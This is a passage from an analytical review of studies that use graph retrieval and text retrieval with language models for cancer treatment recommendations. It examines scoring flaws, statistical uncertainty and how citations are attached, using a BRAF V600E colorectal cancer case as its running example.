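A near match may be dangerous when choosing a cancer drug. Song and colleagues point out that a Cypher query treats ARID1A and ARID1B as distinct genes, while a vector search rates them as very similar. They count this looser matching as an advantage, which is reasonable when a doctor is trying to identify an unknown disease. But a vector search would probably also rate "BRAF V600E melanoma" and "BRAF V600E colorectal cancer" as similar. Fetching the neighbours then adds to the problem, because one step from the BRAF V600E node reaches four of the five findings in the small graph, including the one for melanoma.

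*A prediction model for platinum-resistant recurrence of ovarian cancer* adds a filter for evidence quality. Links from NCCN guidelines get a weight of 1.0, original research 0.8, and reviews and case reports 0.5. The system drops links that score below 0.6 and keeps the ten subgraphs closest to the patient's profile. The filter would keep the melanoma finding, even though the trial studied a different cancer, because the trial is sound original research.

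Similarity can also lead to an answer too general to use. In an example from *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a system that searched by entity answered a question about bladder cancer with "surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, immunotherapy" and missed the treatment for the specific stage of the disease. The example comes from 32 questions on which the paper's own method did much better, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

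### Following the flowchart

Another approach is to go through a guideline's conditions in order, as a doctor would. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, built such a system for three radiology guidelines, on kidney cysts, masses around the ovary and thyroid nodules. A language model first converts the guideline into a graph of clinical states joined by rules. A rule might require a certain imaging pattern and a diameter below 10 cm. The program then takes each patient through the graph:

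1. It starts at an entry state and turns each condition there into a short question.
2. A model answers the questions from the case description.
3. Ordinary code works out which rule the answers satisfy and moves to the next state.
4. The program repeats this until it reaches a risk category or a recommendation, and logs every question and answer.

For the BRAF patient, the questions would be whether the cancer is colorectal, whether it has spread, whether the patient has had treatment, and whether the tumour carries V600E. The software is less likely to drop the cancer type here, since the path can't continue without it. The log also lets a doctor find which question the model got wrong.

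Zhou and Chen tested the system on 347 cases from published reports. Jev, a fast model that scores the answer options without writing out its reasoning, improved from 57.3% to 90.8% with the graph. GPT-4o improved much less when the graph replaced text retrieval, from 80.1% to 82.7%, and on ovarian masses it did better with text retrieval (84.6% against 78.6%). Nobody ran Jev with text retrieval, so it's unclear how much of its lead comes from the graph.

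The typical failure is following the wrong branch because of a near-synonym. In 11 thyroid cases, the model treated "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", a separate term in the guideline, and so placed the patient on a higher-risk branch. A similar mistake in the colorectal case would be to answer yes to V600E when the notes mention only "a BRAF mutation", which could be a different mutation in that gene.

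Real oncology notes are harder to work with than a case description. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists trace 121 lung cancer patients through the NCCN decision tree, using notes that averaged about 55,000 characters, and then had eight model configurations do the same. The best two, GPT-5 (at medium reasoning effort) and o3, each reached the oncologist's treatment for only 36.4% of patients. When two oncologists traced the same patient, they chose the same treatment in 7 of 11 cases, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

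A system that follows paths also has to start in the right place. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 1,586 questions based on NCCN guidelines, and for 35.7% of them, none of the nine models gave a full answer. The failures were concentrated in questions that required choosing between guideline pathways before reasoning within one. The models had no guideline to consult, so retrieval might have helped. But a program that enters the melanoma flowchart by mistake can answer every later question correctly and still recommend the wrong drug.

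### Summaries written in advance

Microsoft's GraphRAG was not designed for finding facts about one patient. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, built it for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, of 600 tokens each in the team's tests.
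2. A language model extracts the entities in each passage and the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each.
3. Software merges entities whose names match exactly, and gives a link more weight if it appears in several passages.
4. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes, and divides those into smaller ones.
5. A language model writes a summary of each community.

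When a question arrives, the software splits the summaries into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates that answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers rated 0, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on podcast transcripts and news articles, and used another language model to judge the answers. The judge rated answers from GraphRAG, and from a graph-free version that summarised the original text, as more comprehensive than those from ordinary text retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons. Text retrieval gave more direct answers, which a doctor choosing a drug usually needs. The team did not compare how often the systems made things up.

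The summaries are the weak point for the BRAF patient. Most findings in a community built around BRAF would be about cancers that respond to BRAF inhibitors, so a summary might report that these drugs work in tumours with V600E, even though this is wrong for colorectal cancer.

Summaries also take time to produce. Building the graph for the podcasts, about a million tokens of text, took 281 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. NCCN revises its guidelines often, so a cancer system would have to rewrite the affected summaries each time.

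Chen and colleagues use summaries of this kind in their prototype. Whether graph retrieval outperformed ordinary RAG depended on the test. With GPT-4.1-mini, graph retrieval alone scored 87.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while ordinary RAG scored 88.5%. On the clinical questions in MMLU, a broader exam set, graph retrieval alone scored 95.2% and ordinary RAG scored 88.7%.

### CliCARE: matching a patient's history to a guideline

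Cancer patients often have years of records, and the right treatment depends on which treatments they have already had. *CliCARE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) matches this whole history against the possible routes through a guideline.

The system first builds a timeline graph of the patient. A model called Longformer picks the most informative sentences from the older records, and the system adds them to the latest note. BERT, a small language model, then extracts events such as diagnoses, scans, biomarker results and treatments. The system links these events to standard medical terms and dates them by hospital visit. Separately, it lists every path through a guideline graph whose nodes are cancers, clinical situations and treatments. For this patient, the correct path would be roughly "metastatic colorectal cancer, progression after chemotherapy, BRAF V600E, encorafenib with cetuximab".

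Next, the system scores each path against the timeline. For every step in the path, it finds the patient event with the most similar description, and adds up these best similarities. For a patient history $T$ and a path $P$ with steps $s_1, \dots, s_l$, the score is

$$\text{Score}(T,P) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{e \in T} \cos(s_j, e)$$

where $s_j$ and $e$ stand for the vectors of the two descriptions.

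The formula does not divide by the number of steps, so longer paths have an advantage. A path with three steps that each match at 0.95 scores 2.85. A path with four steps that each match at 0.75 scores 3.00 and ranks higher, although every step fits the patient less well.

Dividing by $l$ would fix that, but the formula has two other weaknesses. It ignores the order of events, so the dates in the timeline have no effect on the score. It also compares the recommended treatment with treatments the patient has already had. This patient has had FOLFOX, so the last step of a path that ends in FOLFOX matches almost perfectly, while the last step of the path that ends in encorafenib and cetuximab matches poorly because the patient has not tried them.

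A reranking step may correct such mistakes. A language model receives the patient's history, the top-scoring paths and their scores, and reorders the paths by clinical plausibility. It can choose the right path only if that path is among those it receives.

The last stage, which Li and colleagues call expansion, deals with patient events that still have no match. The software matches each one to the step in the top path that is most consistent with the pairs it has already matched. It uses only the top path, so if that path is wrong, expansion ties more of the patient's record to it. The combined graph then goes to a language model, which writes a summary of the case and a recommendation.

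### How well CliCARE performed

Li and colleagues evaluated CliCARE using records of 2,000 patients from Liaoning Cancer Hospital in China, with 200 held out for testing. They also used records of cancer patients from MIMIC-IV, a public American hospital database. The two sets of records differ in language and in the cancers they cover. Breast cancer was the most common specific diagnosis in the Chinese records, while blood cancers were prominent in the American ones.

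Three language models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores from Li and colleagues' conference paper for recommendations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

| Method | Uses a graph | Chinese records | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | No | 2.818 | 3.556 |
| BriefContext | No | 4.468 | 4.233 |
| GNN-RAG | Yes | 3.552 | 3.588 |
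| KG2RAG | Yes | 3.942 | 3.797 |
| MedRAG | Yes | 4.576 | 4.323 |
| CliCARE | Yes | 4.965 | 4.333 |

CliCARE beat standard RAG by a wide margin, but the comparison with BriefContext is more informative. BriefContext uses no graph. It splits long material into pieces, runs the model on each and merges the results. On the Chinese records, its gain over standard RAG was about three quarters of CliCARE's. Two of the graph methods, GNN-RAG and KG2RAG, scored below BriefContext on both sets of records, so using a graph does not guarantee a better answer. On MIMIC-IV, MedRAG scored almost the same as CliCARE.

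Li and colleagues also removed parts of CliCARE to see what each contributed. On the Chinese records, the score fell to 4.630 without expansion, to 4.628 without reranking, and to 2.818 without the step that condenses the record. The scores without condensing match those of standard RAG to three decimal places for both models, on both tasks and both sets of records. That version was therefore probably just standard RAG, with no guideline matching either. The test can't separate the effect of condensing from that of guideline matching, but together with BriefContext's score it suggests that most of the gain on the Chinese records came from handling long records better.

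The scores deserve some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers and was also one of the three judges. On a sample of answers from eight models, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the average scores of three oncologists. This is good evidence that the judges can distinguish strong systems from weak ones, but weaker evidence that they would detect one wrong drug in an otherwise excellent answer. Their average score of 4.965 means that they found almost no faults.

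The judges rated factual accuracy, completeness, clinical soundness and usefulness, but did not score citations separately. A recommendation could get full marks for clinical soundness whether it was based on guidelines "implicitly or explicitly", so an answer could get a 5 there without citing anything.

The preprint's appendix has a second set of averages, under what appears to be an earlier name for the system. There, CliCARE still leads on the Chinese records with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 4.934. On MIMIC-IV it scores 4.213 for recommendations, behind BriefContext (4.376), KG2RAG (4.396) and MedRAG (4.492). The difference between the two sets is unexplained, so CliCARE's narrow lead on MIMIC-IV in the first set may not be real.

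All of these scores measure the final text. Li and colleagues do not report how often the matching step picked the guideline path an oncologist would have chosen. A capable model can write a good recommendation from memory even when the matching step picks the wrong path, so a high score does not show that the match was right.

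## Whether graph retrieval improves cancer treatment recommendations

CliCARE changed several things at once, so its scores can't show how much the graph contributed. To measure what a graph adds, a study has to give the same model the same patients under three conditions: no guideline, passages from the guideline, and a graph built from that guideline. If $s$ is the average score under each condition, then

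$$s_{\text{graph}} - s_{\text{none}} = (s_{\text{text}} - s_{\text{none}}) + (s_{\text{graph}} - s_{\text{text}})$$

Comparing text retrieval with no retrieval measures the benefit of having the guideline at all, while comparing graph retrieval with text retrieval measures what the graph adds. A study that compares a graph system only with an unaided model measures the two benefits together, so readers can easily credit the graph with the whole improvement.

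### Leukaemia under all three conditions

Xu, Dumontier and Sun (2025), in *Using Clinical Guidelines, domain ontology, and LLMs for Personalized Leukemia Treatment Recommendations*, made this comparison for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, using the 2024 NCCN guideline. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since superseded. Each model wrote recommendations for 20 invented patients in four ways:

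1. From the patient description alone.
2. With text retrieval from a plain-text copy of the guideline, which loses the layout of the tables and flowcharts.
3. With text that preserved this layout, and with instructions to reason in steps, from symptoms to risk group to stage of treatment to recommendation.
4. With a graph of decision points and treatments, whose links carry the conditions for moving from one to the next.

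GPT-4's guideline adherence was 0.475 without the guideline, 0.549 with text retrieval, 0.631 with structured text and stepwise reasoning, and 0.662 with the graph. Structured text and stepwise reasoning, without the graph, accounted for 0.082 of the 0.113 improvement over text retrieval. They accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement in the other two models.

That leaves 0.031 for the graph, measured on 20 patients and reported without a margin of error. Even this may overstate the graph's benefit, because Xu and colleagues used the graph to create the test. They extracted valid treatment paths from it, had GPT-4o write a patient to fit each path, and used the same paths to produce the reference answers, so the graph always contained the right answer. If the graph had omitted an exception, the reference answer would have omitted it too, and a model that found the exception in the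 guideline text could have lost marks for mentioning it. The team corrected the graph by hand, which makes such omissions less likely.

The adherence score is also a strange measure. It runs through a list of $n$ key terms, such as "TKI" (a class of targeted drug) and "transplantation", and averages the credit $c_i$ for each:

$$\text{GA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{term in both answer and reference, or in neither} \\ 0.5 & \text{term only in the answer} \\ 0 & \text{term only in the reference} \end{cases}$$

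Suppose a share $p$ of the terms belongs in the reference answer. An answer that listed every term, whatever the patient's condition, would score $(1+p)/2$, and a blank answer would score $1-p$. For any $p$, at least one of these useless answers scores two thirds or more, slightly above GPT-4's 0.662 with the graph. The score may still roughly rank the four set-ups, but 0.662 does not mean that two thirds of the advice followed the guideline.

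A separate score for covering all the required treatment steps rose in the same order (0.462, 0.541, 0.628 and 0.685 for GPT-4), so the ranking doesn't depend on the term list alone, although no clinician rated the answers.

### Two sets of results for breast cancer

In *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Personalized Breast Cancer Treatment Plans*, Mohammed, Mansoor and colleagues (2025) compared two systems of their own with ChatGPT running GPT-4. One system follows Microsoft's GraphRAG and answers from summaries of the graph. The other uses no graph and is an agent, meaning a model carries out several steps in turn. GPT-4o picks relevant page titles from the NCCN breast cancer guideline, the software fetches those pages, and o1-preview writes a treatment plan. Another model call then checks the plan for gaps and can send it back for revision.

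The results in the paper's abstract and results table do not match. According to the abstract, the graph system followed the guideline in 23 of 24 cases, GPT-4 in 22 and the agent in all 24. The table gives 92% for the graph system, 94% for GPT-4 and 100% for the agent, which puts the graph system last instead of second.

The abstract and the table also report different errors. The abstract counts one wrong treatment for the graph system and two for GPT-4. The table lists no wrong treatments, but four missing ones for the graph system, and two missing and one unnecessary for GPT-4. The table's counts match its adherence rates of 92% for the graph system and 94% for GPT-4 if each is out of the 50 recommendations that the paper mentions elsewhere. The abstract may therefore describe a different round of testing, but Mohammed and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their conclusion that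 the graph system "significantly outperformed" GPT-4 in adherence contradicts the table, where GPT-4 scored higher.

Neither version can show which of the two is better. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true success rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

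This gives about 80% to 99% for 23 out of 24, and about 74% to 98% for 22 out of 24. The ranges largely overlap, and the agent's perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 86%. A study would need about 2,500 independent recommendations from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 92% and 94%.

The uncertainty is even larger because the cases were not independent. Mohammed and colleagues asked about each patient in four different wordings, so 24 answers would cover only six patients. One physician rated all the answers, and all the authors work for Mercurial AI, the company behind both systems. The graph system and GPT-4 were one or two answers apart, so a second rater who disagreed about a single borderline plan could have changed their order.

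The agent, which had whole guideline pages and a check for omissions, did best in both versions of the results. However, it used o1-preview, a stronger model than GPT-4, so its lead over GPT-4 can't be credited to retrieval alone.

### Looking up drugs in a curated database

Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, connected a language model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a Dana-Farber Cancer Institute database that matches targeted drugs to biomarkers and cancer types. Experts update the database every month or quarter. The system was up to 95% accurate on queries the team made up and 93% accurate on queries from practising oncologists. The oncologists' queries numbered about 100, according to Dougherty's *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*, the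 institute's own account of the work.

How much the database helped depends on which baseline is right. Dougherty reports that GPT-4o alone scored between 85.9% and 89.3%, depending on the complexity of the prompt. Against that baseline, the best result on synthetic queries is an improvement of about six to nine percentage points. The study's preprint, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, gives only 54% to 69% for the model alone, which would make the improvement several times as large. The preprint counted both exact and partial matches. A change in the scoring or the prompts might explain the gap, but the two accounts don't show whether it does.

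The preprint also reported higher accuracy with a structured database (91% to 99%) than with an unstructured one (73% to 85%). Precision, the share of recommended drugs that were correct, was 79.9% versus 49.0%. If both databases held the same facts, separate fields for drug, biomarker and cancer type improved the results. That would fit the BRAF example, where the danger comes from losing the cancer type.

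However, this tests curated content more than graph search. The answer to each query is a drug that experts have already matched to the patient's mutation and cancer, so the software has to find the right record and the model has to report it. Neither has to follow a chain of links or choose between first-line and second-line treatment.

When a search of the database found no approved drug for a patient, the model sometimes invented one, which accounted for some of the remaining errors. After Jun changed a setting to make the model less "creative", it reported that there was no approved option. Dougherty says other wrong answers still need an explanation. Average accuracy can hide the invented drugs if few test patients lack an approved option. Such patients are common in clinics and are among the most likely to need help from a specialised tool.

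More recently, Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues (2026), in *CIViC MCP*, built and tested a connection that lets a language model request records directly from the CIViC database. They first let Claude Sonnet 4 write its own queries, but it often got the fields wrong, so they wrote the queries in advance and left the model to fill in the mutation, cancer and drug. They then asked GPT-5 about CIViC's evidence on 100 random combinations of these three.

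GPT-5 alone was right 30% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 83% when it browsed the CIViC website as a person would, and to 95% when it used the direct connection. Browsing took about seven minutes per question, compared with 43 seconds for the direct connection. Without access to CIViC, GPT-5 usually answered that there was no evidence, and it missed 65 of the 108 cases in which a record supported an effect.

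GPT-5's score of 30% measures how accurately it answered questions about the contents of one database, not how accurately it chooses cancer drugs. Even a correct answer about a record may not be a sound treatment recommendation. In an example from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, CIViC links the mutation EZH2 Y646F in follicular lymphoma to sensitivity to tazemetostat. The record is accurate, but the drug has since left the market.

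### Graph search against text search

Neither database test compared graph search with an ordinary search of the same text. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, did so for a different task, answering patients' questions after surgery. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout and gave it the same material in three ways:

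- **Graph alone.** Software extracted symptoms, medicines, warning signs and other entities from the text and linked them. The search started at the entities in the question and followed links for up to two steps.
- **Text alone.** The search fetched the eight passages most similar to the question.
- **Hybrid.** The system searched both, then used the entities from the graph to search the text again. Under certain conditions, such as when the hybrid failed to answer, it substituted the answer from the text system.

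Three clinicians rated all the answers to 250 questions without knowing which system had written each one. By majority vote, they judged the hybrid system correct on 96.8% of the questions, the text system on 94.8% and the graph-only system on 56.0%.

The hybrid's lead of two percentage points comes from five questions that it got right and the text system got wrong. There were none the other way round. If the two systems were equally good, the chance that all five would favour the same system is

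$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

The p-value rises to 0.188 after correction for the study's three comparisons, so the hybrid's lead could well be luck. Only two of the five questions were medical. The other three had nothing to do with surgery, and the hybrid was right because it declined to answer them. The text system also supplied 44.8% of the hybrid's answers word for word, which made it hard for the hybrid to do worse than the text system.

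With the graph, the hybrid search found more of the material needed for the answer than text search did (0.851 versus 0.796 on an automated scale from 0 to 1), but it also retrieved more irrelevant material and took more than twice as long. Both systems handled 15 of 20 emergency questions correctly, and both missed a possible blood clot.

The poor result for the graph alone may not carry over to cancer clinics. Patients ask questions like "can I have a glass of wine?", which are hard to match to a graph's terms, whereas an oncologist is more likely to type the name of a drug or mutation. Prabha and colleagues also built their graph with simple rules and no standard medical vocabulary, and they regard 56% as a lower bound for this kind of system. But on many topics, the graph failed when the patient needed an explanation. It answered 90% of the questions about pain management correctly and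 none of the questions about diet. Cancer treatment recommendations also need explanation, including the conditions and exceptions for using the drug.

### When the question needs several facts

Graphs should help most when the answer depends on facts from different parts of a document. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark drawn half from NCCN guidelines and half from old novels. The questions range from single facts to reasoning, summaries and creative writing. The paper compares seven graph methods with text retrieval, using GPT-4o-mini as the model and an automated score for accuracy.

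On the NCCN half, text retrieval with passages reranked by a second model scored 64.7% for single facts and 58.6% for complex reasoning. HippoRAG2, one of the best graph methods, scored 66.3% and 62.0%. Its lead was larger for reasoning, as expected if links help connect distant facts. But it scored lower than text retrieval on summaries, 63.1% against 65.8%. The largest gain from any graph method, 7.4 percentage points, was in creative writing, which matters little for choosing a drug.

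Picking the best graph method for each task overstates the benefit to a hospital that has to choose one method in advance. Only one of the seven graph methods beat reranked text retrieval on single facts, and three beat it on reasoning. The benchmark may also favour graphs, because Xiang and colleagues generated its questions from networks of entities and relationships that they had built from the documents.

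Microsoft's GraphRAG did worse than text retrieval on all four tasks, scoring 38.6% on single facts and 47.0% on reasoning. Very little of what it retrieved was relevant to the question. Even in the mode that uses fewer tokens, it sent the model nearly 40,000 tokens per question, compared with about 1,000 for both text retrieval and HippoRAG2. The graph system that Mohammed and colleagues based on this design missed treatments that their page-reading agent found. Together, these results are a reason to avoid summaries written in advance for this kind of task, but they are weaker evidence about graphs that store each recommendation as a complete record.

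### The results side by side

The scores in this table are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different questions and scoring rules.

| Study and model | Task | No retrieval | Text or web | Graph or structured database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 | Leukaemia treatment | 0.475 | 0.549; 0.631 with structure and stepwise reasoning | 0.662 |
| Mohammed and colleagues, abstract; several models | Breast cancer treatment | 22/24 | 24/24 (agent) | 23/24 |
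| Mohammed and colleagues, results table; several models | Breast cancer treatment | 94% | 100% (agent) | 92% |
| Jun and colleagues, GPT-4o | Matching drugs to biomarkers | 85.9–89.3%; 54–69% in the preprint | 73–85% in the preprint | Up to 95%; 91–99% in the preprint |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, GPT-5 | Reporting CIViC records | 30% | 83% (browsing) | 95% |
| Prabha and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Questions after surgery | Not tested | 94.8% | 56.0% alone; 96.8% with text |
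| Xiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning about NCCN guidelines | Not reported | 58.6% | 47.0–62.0% across seven methods |

Access to a good source usually helps, and well-organised sources seem to help more. The clearest advantages in the last column come from expert-curated databases. When the graph and the text hold the same information, the difference is small and sometimes favours text. In Zhou and Chen's radiology test, for example, GPT-4o improved only slightly when a decision graph replaced text retrieval.

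This evidence doesn't rule out a larger benefit for particular patients. The best argument for a graph is that it can connect a recommendation to an exception on another page, as with BRAF inhibitors and colorectal cancer. If only a few test patients depend on such an exception, graph retrieval could lead to the right recommendation for all of them and barely change the average score. None of these studies reports a separate score for these patients, so this argument remains largely untested.

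### What guideline adherence leaves out

How often a model agrees with guidelines depends heavily on how a study scores responses that contain several recommendations. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* describes an early comparison of GPT-3.5 with NCCN guidelines. Every response contained at least one recommendation that agreed with the guidelines, and 34.3% also contained at least one that did not. The same responses would therefore score 100% if one recommendation had to agree and 65.7% if all of them did.

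Long lists make the lenient rule easier to satisfy. In another study described there, GPT-3.5 suggested a median of 7.5 treatments per patient, compared with 4 in the reference answers. Retrieval could raise a strict score by making the model list fewer drugs, even if its first choice stayed the same.

A strict score has the opposite problem, because it penalises good advice that the reference leaves out. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, recorded a breast cancer team at a British hospital discussing six cases in simulated meetings. MedGemma, an open model for medicine, and ChatGPT-5.2 then recommended treatments using passages from NICE guidelines, but no graph. Depending on the model and the prompt, 56% to 73% of the suggested treatments were not in the team's plan, but experts judged 47% to 78% of these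 extra suggestions clinically appropriate. The team may have considered some of them too obvious to mention.

The same study shows that a model can have high accuracy and still miss most of the interventions a patient should receive. Dhiman and colleagues asked the models to answer "yes", "no" or "not enough information" for 66 possible interventions per patient. Counting "not enough information" as "no", MedGemma was 83.6% accurate and ChatGPT-5.2 was 80.8%. But the right answer was "yes" only about a tenth of the time, so a program that always answered "no" would be about 90% accurate. Of the interventions that patients should have received, MedGemma found 32% and ChatGPT-5.2 found 14%. Counting "not enough information" as "yes" raised these figures to 83% and 91% and put ChatGPT-5.2 ahead.

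These scores also weight every omission equally, although Dhiman and colleagues point out that failing to recommend chemotherapy is unlikely to have the same consequences as omitting an armpit biopsy. Two systems with 92% adherence could therefore pose very different risks to patients.

Another problem is that the guideline is sometimes both the model's source and the answer key. If a newer trial has made a recommendation obsolete, a model that copies the guideline will still score well, while one that follows the trial may lose marks. Doctors also depart from guidelines for good reasons, such as when a patient has another illness that makes a drug too dangerous. *CancerGUIDE* found that doctors don't always agree even when they try to follow the guideline exactly.

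Adherence is still worth measuring because advice that contradicts the current guideline without a reason is usually a mistake, and checking for it is far quicker than waiting years for survival data. But a higher adherence score doesn't show that patients would live longer or suffer fewer side effects.

### Newer models and real patients

The newest model in these comparisons is ChatGPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. Better models may gain less from retrieval because they already know more. In Xu and colleagues' test, using the graph instead of no guideline raised adherence by 0.328 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but by only 0.187 for GPT-4. But GPT-5's result on CIViC shows that a strong model can lack narrow facts that a database supplies. Retrieval will probably help longest with rare mutations and recent approvals, which models are least likely to have learned in training.

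A specialised tool with access to the literature isn't necessarily better than a general model, either. The review *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer* describes tests on three medical benchmarks in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed specialised clinical tools such as OpenEvidence. The benchmarks covered medicine in general, so they may be a poor guide to performance on unusual cancers.

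For cancer treatment, the choice of source may matter more than whether retrieval uses a graph. *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology* (Dukes, Yost and colleagues, 2026) found that a system with guideline retrieval did better than a baseline and a system that relied on the literature. However, the systems also used different underlying models, so the difference can't be attributed to the guidelines alone. The study also didn't test whether a graph would have helped.

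None of the studies in this section followed patients whose doctors used the system, and none measured survival, side effects or quality of life. Jun and colleagues came closest to practice by collecting queries from working oncologists, but they scored the answers without testing their effect on care. Their tool is for research only, and Eliezer Van Allen, whose laboratory built it, told Dougherty that the field needs proper clinical trials. A review, *Implementing generative artificial intelligence in precision oncology*, calls for prospective evaluation at several centres, which means deciding beforehand what to measure and following new patients.

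A trial that compared a graph system with ordinary care could show whether the whole system helps patients. To show whether the graph itself helps, the trial would also need a group whose doctors used the same model with text retrieval from the same guideline.

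## How a citation gets attached to a recommendation

Retrieval can improve a recommendation without making its citation more reliable, because the software often produces the recommendation and the citation in different steps. The model may write the reference from memory or pick it from a numbered list of retrieved items. The system may also search for a source after the model has answered, or copy the provenance stored with a graph link. The table shows how well each method ensures the five things a citation might show.

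| Method | Source exists | Source is relevant | Source supports the sentence | Model used the source | Claim applies to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from memory | Open | Open | Open | Untraceable | Open |
| Picking a numbered item | Secured, if software rejects unknown numbers | Likely | Open | Possible | Open |
| Searching afterwards | Secured, if the search covers real documents | Likely | Open, unless the system checks | Ruled out, unless the model had already seen it | Open |
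| Copying provenance | Secured | Likely | Open | Possible | Open |

None of the methods guarantees the property in the last column, because they all attach a source to a sentence without comparing that source with the patient's record. Filtering the search by cancer type and earlier treatment makes a suitable source more likely, whichever method attaches the citation.

### Writing the reference from memory

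A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely words. Wallat and colleagues note that such models, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors. For the BRAF patient, a model might cite the FDA's real approval notice from April 2020 or an equally plausible one that never existed.

Even when a reference is real, it is unclear where the model got the claim. The model may have learned it in training from the cited document, from a news story about that document, or from dozens of other pages. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document.

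### Picking from a numbered list

Many RAG systems number the retrieved passages or graph links and tell the model to put the right number after each claim. Software then replaces each number with the source's stored title and address.

The model can still cite the wrong document. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that correctly gives a standard adult dose as 100 mg a day. One retrieved document supports that dose, but the model cites another, which gives 10 mg. A doctor who opened the cited document might reject the correct dose.

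The model can also cite the wrong part of the answer. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attaches three citations to the title, which was already in the question, and none to "three months", the answer. A treatment recommendation could similarly have a citation for the drug's name but not for the dose.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see what makes it cite. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run to the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening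 the parts that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed whether the answers were correct.

This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, although van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. If larger models work the same way, they could cite a melanoma trial just because the name "BRAF V600E" appears in both the trial and the question.

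### Searching for a source afterwards

Some systems let the model finish its answer, then search for a document that supports each sentence. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because the search has no effect on the answer. The document may still support the sentence, and a doctor can check it as with any other citation.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. On a fact-checking dataset, citing afterwards covered 74% of the reference sources, compared with 27% for citing during writing. But the citations added afterwards were less often correct, scoring 75% against 94% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Across all four datasets, human raters found citations that were invented or came from outside the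 reference collection in 37% of cases when citing afterwards and 41% when citing during writing. Both averages include set-ups without retrieval, so they don't show how often a search of real documents would produce such citations.

A search for evidence that supports a claim may also miss evidence against it. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had GPT-5.1 choose references for 599 places where people had cited a source. The sample was chosen so that about a third of the human citations contrasted with the text. Only 10.9% of GPT-5.1's references contrasted with the text when it worked from memory, and 10.2% when it could search the web. If a model has written that vemurafenib works in tumours with BRAF V600E, a search for supporting evidence will find the melanoma trial but may miss the trial in which the drug failed against colorectal cancer.

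### Copying the provenance of a graph link

In Chen and colleagues' prototype, each unit of guideline text is stored with its source, section title and exact position in the document. The graph's nodes and links point back to those sections. When the search returns a link, ordinary code can print its source without the model having to write a reference, so the cited document must be a real one that somebody loaded.

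Two steps still separate the document from the recommendation. In the first, a curator or a model turns a passage from the document into a link in the graph. The provenance identifies that passage even if the link misstates it. In Hu and colleagues' diabetes graph, for example, a recommendation that had lost its patient group could still be traced to the right passage.

In the second step, the language model turns the link into a sentence. Suppose the link correctly records that encorafenib with cetuximab is approved for previously treated colorectal cancer, but the model recommends the combination for an untreated patient. The software attaches the same FDA notice it would attach to a correct answer, because it looks up the link's source without checking the sentence.

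The software also has no record of which link the model used. If the search returns five links, the software can print all five sources, including some that had no effect on the answer. It can instead prompt the model to mark the links it used, but this brings back the problems of the numbered list. A program that fills a fixed sentence from one link avoids this uncertainty because no language model writes the recommendation, though it would still repeat any error in the link.

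### Recommendations that combine several links

Suppose the search returns both the 2020 and the 2026 FDA approvals for colorectal cancer with BRAF V600E. A model could combine the two drugs in the 2020 approval, encorafenib and cetuximab, with the previously untreated patients in the trial behind the 2026 approval, and recommend the two drugs alone as a first treatment. The software would print both approval notices, but each would support only part of the recommendation. A doctor would have to read both to notice that the recommendation leaves out the chemotherapy in the 2026 approval.

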